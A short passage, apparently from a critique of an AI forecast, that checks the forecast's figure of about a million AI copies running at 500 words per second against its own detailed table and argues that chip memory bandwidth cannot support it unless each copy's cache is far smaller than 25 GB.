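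The forecast's summary describes about a million copies running at 500 words per second, which is roughly 2.6 times as many tokens as in the detailed table. The chips don't have the bandwidth for this unless each copy's cache is also much smaller than 25 GB.
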